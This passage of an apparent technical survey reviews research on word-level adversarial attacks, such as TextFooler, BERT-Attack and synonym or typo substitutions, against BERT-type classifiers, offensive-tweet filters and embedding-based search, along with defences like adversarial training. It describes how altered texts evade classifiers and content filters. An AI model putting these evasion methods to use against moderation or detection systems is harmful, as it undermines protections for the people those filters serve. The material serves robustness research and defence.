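If synonyms with different vectors cause the errors, moving their vectors together should help. Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, tested this with a method called Fast Triplet Metric Learning. While the classifier trains, an extra loss pulls each word towards its synonyms and pushes it away from randomly chosen other words. For a word w, the loss is

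average distance to its synonyms − average of min(distance, α) to the random words + α

Suppose α is 6, "dull" is at distance 2 from its synonym "dreary" and 4 from its synonym "boring", and the random words "film" and "Paris" are at distances 5 and 7 from it. The loss is 3 − (5 + 6)/2 + 6 = 3.5, where 3 is the average distance to the synonyms and the distance to "Paris" is capped at α. Training can lower the loss by moving "dreary" and "boring" closer or "film" further away, but moving "Paris" further away does not change the loss because it is already beyond 6. If the method did not push random words away, it would pull together all words that are linked through some word with two meanings. Yang and colleagues found that clean accuracy was lowest when they set α to zero, which removes this push.

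To test the vectors separately from the rest of the method, they froze them and trained new classifiers on IMDB reviews with no other defence. For BERT, they froze only the table of input vectors and trained the layers above it.

| Network | Frozen vectors | Clean accuracy | Under PWWS | Under genetic attack | Under particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | GloVe | 89.3% | 0.9% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
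| Convolutional | Retrained | 87.3% | 79.9% | 80.7% | 80.0% |
| Recurrent | GloVe | 89.4% | 1.9% | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Recurrent | Retrained | 87.8% | 80.7% | 81.0% | 80.9% |
| BERT | Original BERT | 92.5% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 8.2% |
| BERT | Retrained | 90.3% | 79.7% | 80.4% | 79.0% |

Networks using GloVe vectors had almost no robustness, and they tend to have little under TextFooler too. Retraining the vectors raised accuracy under attack to about 80% for all three networks and lowered clean accuracy by around two points. The benefit also transferred between networks. A convolutional network using vectors retrained with a recurrent network kept 79.2% accuracy under PWWS. Retraining had the largest effect of any embedding change on robustness in these comparisons, far larger than the difference between GloVe and word2vec.

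The attacks in this test used the same synonym list as the training, which gave each word up to eight of its nearest neighbours in counter-fitted GloVe vectors. After training, "substantial" was on average 0.0004 away from the words in one of its synonym groups, compared with 6.69 for unrelated words, so swapping it for one of those synonyms hardly changed the input. An attacker using another source of synonyms, such as WordNet, would make many swaps that the training never covered. Yang and colleagues did not test attacks with a different list, and 80% is probably too optimistic for an attacker who uses one.

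In the same experiments, Yang and colleagues also trained ordinary networks without freezing the word vectors and ran the same three attacks, plus a fourth that uses only the predicted label. The frozen version kept more accuracy in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but usually by only a few points. Under PWWS, the convolutional network kept 0.9% accuracy with frozen GloVe vectors and 0.6% when GloVe was only the starting point, both too low to be useful in practice.

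The method needed a change to BERT's tokenizer, because a word that BERT splits into pieces has no single vector to move. Yang and colleagues added whole words to the vocabulary, increasing it from 30,522 entries to 59,734. Accuracy under the PWWS attack was 64.7% when the vocabulary covered the 30,000 most frequent words in the data set and 81.2% when it covered 50,000. Ordinary fine-tuning with the larger vocabulary left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

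## BERT and other fine-tuned transformers under attack

In early comparisons, transformers seemed harder to fool than recurrent networks. *Seq2Sick* (2018) attacked networks that turn one text into another, changing input words until a chosen keyword appeared in the output. Its success rate was 17% lower against a transformer than against a recurrent network. However, that transformer also split words into pieces, so the difference could be due to the network, the tokenizer or both.

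### Recurrent networks and BERT in 2019

Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, compared three sentiment classifiers on Yelp reviews: a recurrent network with an attention layer, BERT, and a small three-layer BERT that had no pre-training. They attacked 100 reviews that all three classified correctly, and each attack could change only one word. These are the success rates:

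| Attack | Recurrent | BERT without pre-training | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word in a random place | 1.1% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Synonym from a list | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Word chosen by its attention score (best of four versions) | 62% | 35% | 17% |
| Most important word, any replacement | 79% | 53% | 52% |
| Most important word, replacement that moves the text's vector least | 78% | 53% | 50% |

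Only the synonym row is a word-level attack in the usual sense. The last three rows allow any word in the vocabulary, which can produce strange phrases like "such ostensibly a nice treat" in one altered review. When Hsieh and colleagues showed people the texts from the last row, the readers' judgments matched the original label for 68.8% of the texts made to fool BERT and 52.1% of those made to fool the recurrent network. With only two labels, 52.1% is close to guessing, so the high success rates come partly from texts that had become unclear to people too.

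On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs similar to SNLI, BERT's advantage against synonyms was smaller. The list attack fooled the recurrent network on 63% of pairs and BERT on 56%. In machine translation, an attack that could change up to three words forced a chosen keyword into a recurrent network's output 27.5% of the time and a transformer's 10.5% of the time.

### TextFooler and BERT-Attack

Jin and colleagues attacked a fine-tuned BERT and two networks on GloVe vectors with TextFooler later in 2019. They used 1,000 texts from each data set. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack, and the share of words changed:

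| Data | Convolutional, GloVe | Recurrent, GloVe | BERT | Words changed (convolutional / recurrent / BERT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 78.0% → 2.8% | 80.7% → 3.1% | 86.0% → 11.5% | 14.3% / 14.9% / 16.7% |
| IMDB | 89.2% → 0.0% | 89.8% → 0.3% | 90.9% → 13.6% | 3.5% / 5.1% / 6.1% |
| Yelp | 93.8% → 1.1% | 96.0% → 2.1% | 97.0% → 6.6% | 8.3% / 10.6% / 13.9% |
| AG News | 91.5% → 1.5% | 91.3% → 3.8% | 94.2% → 12.5% | 15.2% / 18.6% / 22.0% |
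| Fake news | 96.7% → 15.9% | 94.0% → 16.4% | 97.8% → 19.3% | 11.0% / 10.1% / 11.7% |

BERT is fragile, but sturdier than the networks before it. TextFooler turned about 87% of BERT's correct answers on AG News into errors. Under attack, BERT still classified 12.5% of the stories correctly, compared with 1.5% for the convolutional network. The attack also had to change nine or ten words of an average 43-word story for BERT, compared with six or seven for the convolutional network, and it needed 357 queries instead of 228.

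Which summary matters depends on the attacker. If someone can query a filter freely, a filter that is right 12.5% of the time is about as useless as one that is right 1.5% of the time. If queries are limited, or if a person will read the altered text, the extra queries and changed words are a real obstacle. (Critics have since argued that many of these altered texts no longer mean the same thing, which a later section covers.)

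BERT's advantage also depends on the task. On SNLI sentence pairs, BERT kept 4.0% accuracy under attack, while two older networks designed for sentence pairs kept 3.5% and 5.1%.

As with RoBERTa under PWWS, the damage depends on finding the right words to replace. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in AG News stories but picked them at random, BERT kept 80.8% accuracy. Attacks reused from other models also did little harm on long IMDB reviews. BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the reviews that had fooled the convolutional network and 87.9% of those that had fooled the recurrent one. It correctly classified 67.7% and 59.3% of the SNLI pairs made to fool the two older networks.

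In 2020, Li and colleagues attacked fine-tuned BERT classifiers with BERT-Attack, which uses BERT itself to propose replacements. They compared it with TextFooler and the genetic attack:

| Data | BERT before | Under genetic attack | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack | Words changed (TextFooler / BERT-Attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 95.6% | 31.0% | 6.6% | 5.1% | 12.8% / 4.1% |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 45.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 6.1% / 4.4% |
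| AG News | 94.2% | 51% | 12.5% | 10.6% | 22.0% / 15.4% |
| Fake news | 97.8% | 58.3% | 19.3% | 15.5% | 11.7% / 1.1% |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 14.7% | 4.0% | 7.4% | 18.5% / 12.4% |

BERT-Attack lowers accuracy only slightly more than TextFooler, but it changes far fewer words. On Yelp, it replaced about six words per review, compared with about 20 for TextFooler. The same classifiers look fairly robust under the genetic attack, so a paper that used only that attack could have reported that BERT keeps about half its accuracy. (The genetic attack's IMDB and fake-news figures come from only 50 texts each.)

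BERT-Attack also nearly eliminated BERT's lead over the recurrent network on IMDB. Under TextFooler, BERT had 13.6% accuracy and the recurrent network 0.3%. Under BERT-Attack, BERT had 11.4%, its larger version 12.4% and the recurrent network 10.2%. On Yelp, BERT kept its lead, with 5.1% for BERT, 8.2% for its larger version and 1.1% for the recurrent network.

This is the opposite of what Garg and Ramakrishnan found on Amazon reviews, and it weakens their idea that a BERT classifier is partly protected against words that BERT proposes. But BERT-Attack limits how many words it can change, which may have kept some of the recurrent network's answers correct.

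### Possible reasons for BERT's advantage

Hsieh and colleagues explain the advantage by the way attention works. In a self-attention layer, position i draws on word j according to the score

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ x_j

where x_i and x_j are the vectors at the two positions and W_Q and W_K are learned weight matrices. If a swap moves the vector of word j by Δ, only one score changes at each position, and it changes by x_iᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ Δ. Suppose that Δ has length at most δ and that the vectors x_i are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. The average size of the change is then at most

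C × δ / √d

where C is the product of the sizes (norms) of the two matrices. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, so √d is about 28 and most scores hardly move. In a simple recurrent network, each state feeds into the next, so a changed word alters every state after it.

The proof is a weak explanation for a full BERT. It covers only the scores in one layer, but the swapped word also changes the content that attention passes to the other positions. It also assumes that word vectors are spread evenly over a sphere, which real ones are not. Hsieh and colleagues' plots show the change reaching the whole sentence in BERT's later layers. However, they found that a one-word attack moved BERT's vectors less than the recurrent network's, by 56% of their length on average compared with 83%.

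Their experiments give some support to the related idea that BERT spreads its attention over more words. In "I truly enjoyed my visit here", the recurrent network put 53% of its attention on "enjoyed", while BERT's largest weight was 23%, on "truly". Replacing the word with the most attention fooled the recurrent network on 62% of reviews and BERT on 17%. But an attacker who can test the effect of removing each word doesn't need the attention scores, and an attack of this kind fooled BERT about half the time. When it replaced "enjoyed" with "jammed", BERT's attention weights barely changed, but its prediction flipped to negative.

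In the synonym row of the table, the attack's success rate falls from 27% for the recurrent network to 15% for the three-layer BERT without pre-training and 6% for full BERT, so both BERT's architecture and its pre-training seem to help. The evidence for pre-training is thin, because the two BERTs differ by only nine reviews out of 100 and full BERT also has more layers. When the attack could use any word, pre-training made almost no difference (53% against 50%). GloVe likewise helped slightly against synonyms but not against trigger words. Yuan and colleagues' transfer tests, in which BERT-type models resisted reused attacks best, also suggest that pre-training helps.

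There is less evidence for subword tokenization as a cause. Tokenization mattered most in Yuan and colleagues' transfer tests, but those don't measure resistance to direct attacks. When BERT-Attack skipped every word that BERT splits into pieces, BERT's accuracy under attack on Yelp rose only from 5.1% to 7.1%, so these words are a small part of the weakness. Bursztein and colleagues' comparison of tokenizers used attacks that change letters. None of these experiments shows that word pieces protect against synonym substitutions.

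Jin and colleagues observed that more accurate models were generally harder to attack. Better training may produce both accuracy and robustness, without one causing the other. Their results also include exceptions. For example, on AG News, the convolutional network was slightly more accurate than the recurrent one before the attack but less accurate after it.

### RoBERTa, DeBERTa and newer encoders

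Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, attacked four fine-tuned encoders on complete test sets rather than samples. BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3 are general-purpose encoders, and BGE-M3 is a newer, larger model built to produce text embeddings. Besides film reviews, Wang and Lin used MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, and SciTail, which asks whether a scientific statement follows from a text. The first four columns of results show accuracy under TextFooler, and the last shows average accuracy on the same four data sets under TextBugger, which mixes misspellings with word swaps.

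| Encoder | Parameters | SST-2 | MR | MRPC | SciTail | TextBugger average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 109 million | 6.6% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 44.5% | 21.6% |
| RoBERTa | 124 million | 7.8% | 6.8% | 6.1% | 42.8% | 26.1% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 184 million | 8.6% | 9.9% | 3.0% | 47.0% | 29.4% |
| BGE-M3 | 567 million | 6.6% | 5.2% | 4.8% | 45.0% | 29.7% |

Under TextFooler, the encoders are within six points of each other on every data set. DeBERTa is ahead on three of the four, but the largest model, BGE-M3, never leads. The newer encoders have a clearer advantage under TextBugger, probably because they handle misspellings better.

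The data set affects accuracy under attack much more than the encoder does. All four models kept more than 40% accuracy on SciTail and less than 10% on the others. This is probably because a few word swaps can easily stop a statement from following from a text but can rarely make an unrelated statement follow. Jin and colleagues saw a similar imbalance with fake news, where it was easy to make a real article look fake and much harder to do the reverse.

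Reported accuracy for the same encoder also varies between papers. For BERT on MR under TextFooler, Jin and colleagues report 11.5% accuracy, Formento and colleagues 13.8%, and Wang and Lin 3.9%. That range is wider than the gap between BERT and DeBERTa in Wang and Lin's own test, so a BERT figure from one paper can't be compared with a DeBERTa figure from another.

Other recent comparisons mostly agree that RoBERTa is slightly harder to fool than BERT. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) found that most successful attacks changed only one word. Attacks that succeeded with one to three changes were most common against the recurrent network, followed by BERT and then RoBERTa. The order reversed for attacks that needed four or more changes. This reversal isn't evidence against RoBERTa, because a text misclassified after one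 change isn't counted among those that needed four. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* doesn't allow a direct comparison, since it tested BERT on film reviews and RoBERTa on question answering.

ALBERT, a version of BERT whose layers share weights, is harder to rank for robustness. Wang and Lin left it out, and Yuan and colleagues average its transfer results with those of BERT and RoBERTa.

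ModernBERT, an encoder from the end of 2024, has been tested on a different task, detecting AI-written text. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) fine-tuned it for this on both original and altered texts. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random AI-written text higher than a random human-written one, was 0.998 on texts with simple character changes and 0.962 on texts with synonym replacement. With false alarms limited to 1%, however, it caught only 53.3% of the texts altered with a mix of word-level attacks. These tests didn't include BERT, so they show that a recent encoder is still vulnerable to word-level attacks, but not whether it is more robust than BERT.

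### Two BERT systems on offensive tweets

Two classifiers built on the same encoder can differ more in robustness than two classifiers built on different encoders. *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan, 2022) tested two BERT systems, NULI and vradivchev, that had come first and second in a competition to detect offensive tweets. It compared them with MIDAS (a vote among convolutional and recurrent networks), Google's Perspective (a convolutional network on GloVe vectors) and a list of offensive words.

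The attack was a transferred one. It altered each tweet until one system no longer flagged it and then tested the result on the others. The replacements came from GloVe vectors that the researchers had trained further on 8.5 million deleted tweets, which included creative spellings of swear words. The table shows the share of offensive tweets each system caught in two collections, OLID and SOLID, averaged over the systems that guided the attack:

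| System | OLID before | OLID after | Drop | SOLID before | SOLID after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NULI (BERT) | 61% | 35% | 26 | 96% | 52% | 44 |
| vradivchev (BERT) | 69% | 32% | 37 | 93% | 39% | 54 |
| MIDAS | 66% | 37% | 29 | 99% | 56% | 43 |
| Perspective | 68% | 41% | 27 | 97% | 54% | 43 |
| Word list | 54% | 38% | 16 | 82% | 41% | 41 |

Leaving out the word list, Rusert and colleagues conclude that the BERT system NULI was the most robust because it had the smallest drop on OLID, and that vradivchev, also a BERT system, was the least robust because it had the largest. The conclusion about NULI depends on the measure. NULI also caught the fewest offensive tweets before the attack, and afterwards both BERT systems caught fewer than any of the others. On SOLID, NULI's drop was about the same as those of MIDAS and Perspective.

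The averages also favour NULI because no system was tested on tweets altered to fool it, and the tweets altered to fool NULI lowered the other systems' scores the most. But NULI still lost much less than vradivchev, the other BERT system, on the same altered tweets. On OLID, NULI lost 18 points and vradivchev 29 when MIDAS guided the attack, and they lost 22 and 37 when Perspective did.

Rusert and colleagues suspect that preprocessing explains the gap. NULI turns emojis into words and splits hashtags, which gives BERT more context. The other system deletes stop words, so it depends more heavily on the offensive words that the attack changes. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by swapping the two systems' preprocessing.

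### How adversarial training changes the ranking

Adversarial training means training a model on altered texts that keep their original labels. Early attempts gave modest gains. When Jin and colleagues added TextFooler's altered texts to BERT's training data, the model's accuracy on MR under a new TextFooler attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. The same approach with BERT-Attack raised accuracy under attack on MultiNLI from 7.9% to 23.1%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by half a percentage point.

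Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, compared seven versions of this idea on a small BERT. Some add reworded copies of the training texts beforehand, some swap words throughout training, and some add small amounts of numerical noise to the word vectors. The table shows one of each kind, with the attack success rates averaged over TextFooler, A2T, BAE and the particle swarm:

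| Training | Attacks on MR | Attacks on IMDB | TextFooler alone on IMDB | Clean accuracy on MR | Training time on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0% | 63.8% | 80.6% | 85.3% | 79 minutes |
| Texts translated to another language and back | 56.5% | 41.6% | 45.9% | 85.0% | 211 minutes |
| Word swaps from BERT-Attack | 56.1% | 52.6% | 72.8% | 84.6% | 1,495 minutes |
| Noise in the word vectors | 60.5% | 66.2% | 94.7% | 86.6% | 158 minutes |

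Adding noise to the word vectors improved clean accuracy but made BERT easier to fool with TextFooler, probably because small changes to a vector imitate real word swaps poorly. Altinisik and colleagues conclude that swapping words during training gives the best robustness, but back-translation seems at least as good a choice based on their averages. It nearly matched word swaps on MR, clearly beat them on IMDB and took about a seventh of the time.

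Formento and colleagues' method, SemRoDe, gets much larger gains from the same kind of altered texts. An attack first rewrites 10% of the training data. Training then minimises

ordinary loss + λ × distance between the original and altered texts' vectors

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The distance compares the two groups of vectors as a whole, just before the classifier head, so the model learns to place altered texts in the same region as normal ones. Accuracy on MR shows what this does to the ranking of BERT and RoBERTa:

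| Training | BERT, clean | BERT, under TextFooler | RoBERTa, clean | RoBERTa, under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.0% | 13.8% | 89.6% | 12.0% |
| TextFooler's texts added | 85.6% | 11.8% | 90.0% | 21.4% |
| Noise in the word vectors (FreeLB++) | 84.2% | 16.4% | 91.6% | 20.0% |
| SemRoDe | 85.8% | 39.0% | 88.8% | 54.8% |

BERT is slightly more accurate than RoBERTa under attack with ordinary training, but RoBERTa leads by almost 16 points with SemRoDe. The gains also carry over to attacks that use other sources of synonyms. After training on TextFooler's swaps, accuracy under PWWS rose from 21.2% to 37.8% for BERT and from 24.0% to 51.8% for RoBERTa. Because the undefended ranking may not hold after such a defence, it makes sense to compare encoders with the defence applied.

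Wang and Lin's defences widened the gaps between encoders in the same way. Their largest gains came from temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by about 10 during training before turning them into probabilities. On SST-2 under TextFooler, it raised BERT's accuracy from 6.6% to 43.3%, RoBERTa's from 7.8% to 48.9%, BGE-M3's from 6.6% to 47.6% and DeBERTa's from 8.6% to 56.1%. The gap between the most and least accurate encoders grew from two points to almost 13. Training took only about 10% longer, whereas three methods that add noise to the vectors took 2.6 to 6.3 times as long and left BERT's accuracy at 10.7% or less.

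These gains may be partly an illusion. A model trained with its raw scores divided by 10 tends to make those scores much larger. If it then runs without the division, its confidence will be close to 0% or 100% on almost every text. TextFooler chooses words using small changes in that confidence, so it could miss harmful swaps. Wang and Lin argue that their method counteracts this problem, but they ran both attacks with the default settings, which don't rescale the confidence scores. An attacker who sees those scores could rescale them before searching.

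## Results for sentence encoders and embeddings from large language models

The attacks on BERT and its relatives all tried to change a classifier's predicted label. People often use sentence encoders and embeddings from large language models without a classifier, to compare texts, group documents and run search engines. Researchers therefore usually measure either how far the vector moves when the text changes or how much worse a search engine performs.

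### What movement and search quality can show

The usual measure of movement is the cosine similarity between the original text's vector and the altered text's vector. It needs no labels and no task, so it is cheap. But the number depends on how the embedding uses its space. Take any embedding whose vectors have length 1 and append the number 2 to every vector. Two texts that had similarity c now have similarity (c + 4)/5:

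| Pair of texts | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|
| A review and its altered copy | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| A review and an unrelated text | 0.10 | 0.82 |

The altered copy now seems very close to the original, but every search still returns the same results in the same order, because the new similarity rises whenever the old one does. Real embeddings often have a large shared component like this, which may be why Mahajan and colleagues found high similarities between random words in several language-model embeddings.

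A simple correction is to divide the similarity lost after the change by the similarity lost for unrelated texts. This gives 0.20/0.90 before and 0.04/0.18 after, which is 0.22 both times. The correction still ignores the direction in which the embedding moves, and a classifier or search engine may be sensitive to only some directions.

Search quality is closer to what users care about. A common measure is nDCG@10, which is computed from the first ten results. If only one passage in the collection answers the query, the score is 1/log₂(rank + 1) when that passage is in the top ten and zero otherwise. Falling from first place to second therefore lowers the score by 37%.

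When embeddings have length 1, search ranks the right passage r above a wrong passage w if q · (r − w) is positive, where q is the query's vector. If rewording the query moves its vector by Δ, this score difference changes by Δ · (r − w). A small movement can swap the two passages if their scores were nearly tied, while a large one may leave r ranked first if no other passage scored close to it. The drop in search quality therefore depends on both the embedding and the collection being searched.

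### The claim that embeddings barely change

Singh, Singh and Vatsal (2024), in *Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text*, concluded that large language models are robust to noise because their vectors change little. They altered texts with scanning errors, typos, missing words, synonyms and other changes, then compared the vectors of the original and altered versions. When a set of essays was altered with one kind of change, the average cosine similarity was 0.98 for OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, 0.98 for BERT and 0.50 for LLaMA. With two kinds, it was 0.95, 0.95 and 0.39, respectively.

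The figures for ada-002 and BERT are weak evidence of robustness. Ada-002 belongs to one of the model families that give random words high similarity scores. If two unrelated essays scored 0.90, a score of 0.98 would mean, by the corrected measure above, that the damage had moved the vector a fifth of the way to an unrelated essay. For BERT, Singh and colleagues used the vector of the special first token, which represents a sentence poorly before fine-tuning.

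Singh and colleagues also excluded the most heavily altered texts, discarding any whose word overlap with the original was below 0.7. Overlap is the number of distinct words in both texts divided by the number in either. A text of 20 different words stays above that limit with three words replaced (17/23, or 0.74), but not with four. TextFooler changed an average of 16.7% of the words when it attacked BERT on film-review sentences, so the filter would discard many of its results.

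Some of the changes, such as replacing words with their antonyms, should move the vector. If the similarity between the original and altered texts is still 0.98 after "good" becomes "bad", the embedding does not reflect the reversal of meaning.

An attacked text can be misclassified even if its similarity to the original really is 0.98. Suppose the average positive review and the average negative review have a similarity of 0.97. Their vectors are 0.24 apart, so the midpoint is 0.12 from each. A similarity of 0.98 corresponds to a distance of 0.20, so an edit that keeps this similarity could still move a typical positive review past the midpoint to the negative side. Fine-tuned BERT classifiers lost most of their accuracy under TextFooler, which shows that small edits can do this sort of damage.

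LLaMA's low score is also weak evidence about embeddings such as Qwen3's, which come from models with a great deal of extra training on pairs of related texts. Singh and colleagues took LLaMA's vectors from a general language model.

### Random synonyms and two fine-tuned encoders

Chavan, Patankar and colleagues (2023), in *SenTest*, measured movement and accuracy on the same texts. They fine-tuned two sentence encoders, MPNet and DistilRoBERTa, on four classification tasks, then altered the test texts in three ways: synonyms for some of the words, neighbouring keys for some of the letters, and a random shuffle of all the words. The results for MPNet were:

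| Data | Average words | Clean accuracy | Synonyms | Typos | Shuffled | Similarity after synonyms | Similarity after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (questions) | 10 | 96.6% | 95.4% | 80.0% | 76.8% | 0.981 | 0.749 |
| Emotion (tweets) | 19 | 93.3% | 78.7% | 75.5% | 81.8% | 0.812 | 0.848 |
| IMDB | 235 | 93.8% | 93.2% | 91.1% | 85.5% | 0.973 | 0.723 |
| BBC News | 421 | 97.3% | 97.6% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 0.990 | 0.980 |

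Replacing words with synonyms lowered scores by at most about one point, except on the tweets, where they fell by almost 15. DistilRoBERTa followed the same pattern, falling from 92.7% to 76.7% on the tweets. Chavan and colleagues don't explain this exception. The tweets are labeled by emotion, so a single adjective often determines the label. The replacement tool chose words with similar vectors without considering context, so some of the "synonyms" may have expressed a different emotion. Chavan and colleagues say they replaced only adjectives and adverbs, which may explain the small loss on TREC, since many ten-word questions have few of either.

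After synonym swaps, the average similarity was within 0.015 of the share of predictions that stayed the same, for both encoders on all four data sets. On the tweets, for example, MPNet kept 82.6% of its predictions and had an average similarity of 0.812. The likely reason is that fine-tuning pulls texts with the same label into a tight group. Few tweets would then have a similarity near 0.81, because most would have hardly moved and about a fifth would have moved into another group.

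Shuffled BBC stories kept a similarity of 0.98, although few people would call a story with its words in random order the same text. A small network trained to tell shuffled stories from ordinary ones, using MPNet's vectors, was right 99.8% of the time. The difference was easy to find in the vectors even though cosine similarity gave almost no sign of it. (The shuffling routine also removes capitals and punctuation, so the network may have detected those instead of the word order.)

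### Commercial embeddings and damaged documents

*SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025) compares five commercial embeddings with four older measures of text similarity, such as counting shared words. In one of its five tests, transformation robustness, an embedding passes on a document if the document is closest to copies with superficial damage, next closest to its summary, and furthest from copies whose meaning has changed.

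| Embedding or measure | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| Levenshtein ratio (share of characters in common after the fewest edits) | 0.333 |
| Google gemini-embedding-001 | 0.319 |
| BM25 (weighted word counts) | 0.283 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.243 |
| Voyage-3-large | 0.229 |
| ROUGE (overlap of word sequences) | 0.178 |
| Jaccard (overlap of distinct words) | 0.163 |
| Cohere embed-v4.0 | 0.070 |
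| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.011 |

This table is a poor basis for choosing an embedding to withstand synonym attacks, even though it seems to show that commercial embeddings are brittle and that plain character matching does better. The main text mentions synonym replacement as an example of superficial damage, but the appendix lists only random capitals, the deletion of every tenth character, and digits in place of letters (so that "film" becomes "f1lm").

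The changes meant to alter the meaning are also strange. The appendix lists shuffled sentences and shuffled words. A news story with its sentences reordered still covers the same events, but an embedding that keeps it close to the original scores lower. A low score can therefore mean that the embedding ignores order, as Chavan and colleagues found, and is weak evidence of how it handles noise.

The definition of the score is also inconsistent. In the main text, it is the share of documents for which all three parts of the ordering hold at once. In the appendix, it is the share for which each part holds, averaged over the three parts. Several scores for single data sets are almost exactly one third. The appendix's definition gives that value when one part always holds and the other two never do, whereas under the main text's definition it would be a coincidence.

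The weakness of text-embedding-3-small to heavy character damage is probably real. On either definition, it almost never placed all three damaged copies closer to the document than it placed the document's summary. Goel and colleagues still gave it the best score for grouping documents by topic.

### One changed word in a search query

The most useful evidence on synonyms comes from the 2026 tests of search systems by Li and colleagues. They tested eight embeddings:

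- Contriever and BGE-M3, which are BERT-type encoders with 110 million and 561 million parameters
- Qwen3, Linq and GTE, general-purpose embeddings from language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters
- ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed, embeddings from language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and extra training for queries that need reasoning

They altered the queries and left the passages alone, using four collections: MS MARCO (web searches), NQ (questions to Google), HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) and FiQA (financial questions). They made five kinds of change, averaged the results over five random runs, and reported the share of nDCG@10 that each embedding lost. These are the losses on MS MARCO for four of the five changes:

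| Change to the query | Example | Loss of search quality |
|---|---|---|
| One word replaced by a synonym | "come out" becomes "arriving out" | 22–27% for every embedding |
| Whole query paraphrased | "why does king from tekken wear a mask" becomes "Why the King of Tekken Wears a Mask" | 13–20% |
| One word misspelled | "party" becomes "paryt" | About 42% for Contriever, 27% for DIVER and ReasonEmbed, 17% for BGE-M3, 6–12% for Qwen3, Linq and GTE |
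| Stop words removed | "where does the donkey talk in the bible" becomes "donkey talk bible" | 3–10% |

Sentence encoders and language-model embeddings differ in their robustness to typos but not to synonyms. A synonym did roughly two to four times as much damage as a typo to the three general-purpose language-model embeddings, but less damage than a typo to Contriever. Not all language-model embeddings handle typos better, since DIVER and ReasonEmbed did worse on them than BGE-M3.

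The fifth kind of change swaps two words in the query. Contriever was the most robust to it, losing only about 3% on NQ, while several language-model embeddings lost more. A possible explanation is that language models process text from left to right, so moving a word changes the context of the words after it. GTE, which processes text in both directions, did about as well as the BERT-type encoders. Li and colleagues tested this explanation by converting the smallest Qwen3 embedding model to process text in both directions and training it further on MS MARCO. This did not consistently make it more robust, though the conversion may need much more training than they gave it.

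The losses are relative, so they don't show each embedding's original score. GTE scored 46.0 on the unaltered MS MARCO queries. A loss of 27% would lower that to 33.6, still above the scores of ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed on unaltered queries (31.4 to 32.3). Someone choosing an embedding for ordinary web search should probably look at the scores on unaltered queries first.

Li and colleagues left BM25 out of these tests, so the results don't show whether any of the embeddings handles synonyms better than word counts do. On MS MARCO, BM25 scored 21.8 on unchanged text, and Contriever fell to about 23.6 with one typo per query.

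#### Why short queries suffer more

Li and colleagues suggest that the losses depend on query length. MS MARCO queries average 6.0 words, so one swap changes a sixth of the query. HotpotQA questions average 17.6 words, so one swap changes about a seventeenth, and the other words can still lead to the right passage. Paraphrasing fits the same pattern, with losses of about 3% on HotpotQA, 13–20% on MS MARCO and something in between on NQ, where queries average 9.2 words.

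This explanation is sensible, and it is consistent with attacks on classifiers, which succeed more often on single sentences than on long reviews. The evidence is thin, though, because the four collections differ in many ways besides length, and FiQA doesn't fit the pattern. Its queries, at 10.8 words, are longer than NQ's, yet Li and colleagues name it alongside MS MARCO as a collection where paraphrasing is especially disruptive.

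Some of the loss also comes from poor synonyms. Each replacement was either the nearest neighbour in counter-fitted vectors or the first synonym in WordNet, with no check on whether it fitted the sentence. "When did the apple iphone se arriving out" is a worse query than the original, and an embedding can't be expected to treat the two as identical.

### Crowded vectors and fragile searches

Li and colleagues looked for a property of embeddings that predicts their fragility. For each embedding, they averaged the cosine similarity of 100,000 random pairs of passages. A high average means that the vectors point in similar directions. They then compared this average with the loss of search quality across seven embeddings, leaving out Contriever because its passage scores also depend on the length of the vectors.

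| Change to the query | NQ | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Synonym | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

These figures are correlations, where 1 means that the more crowded embeddings always lost more, in exact proportion. They are high, but each is calculated from seven points, and the two for HotpotQA are not statistically significant by the usual standard. Li and colleagues also calculated 36 correlations, using two measures of geometry, six measures of robustness and three collections, so a few strong ones could arise by chance. But the pattern for misspellings and synonyms recurs in all three collections, so chance is a less likely explanation.

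The figure of 0.97 has limited use because replacing words with synonyms reduces every embedding's performance on MS MARCO by 22% to 27%, so crowding only predicts differences within that five-point range.

Crowding also doesn't seem to cause the fragility. Li and colleagues retrained the smallest Qwen3 embedding with a penalty for similar vectors. On FiQA, its average similarity fell from 0.80 to 0.14 and its clean score stayed at 35.5, but the embedding was no more robust overall. This can happen because a component that all vectors share, such as the appended number 2, raises every similarity without changing the rankings, so removing it lowers the average similarity but leaves the search results the same. Crowding may be a by-product of some kinds of training that also leave an embedding fragile.

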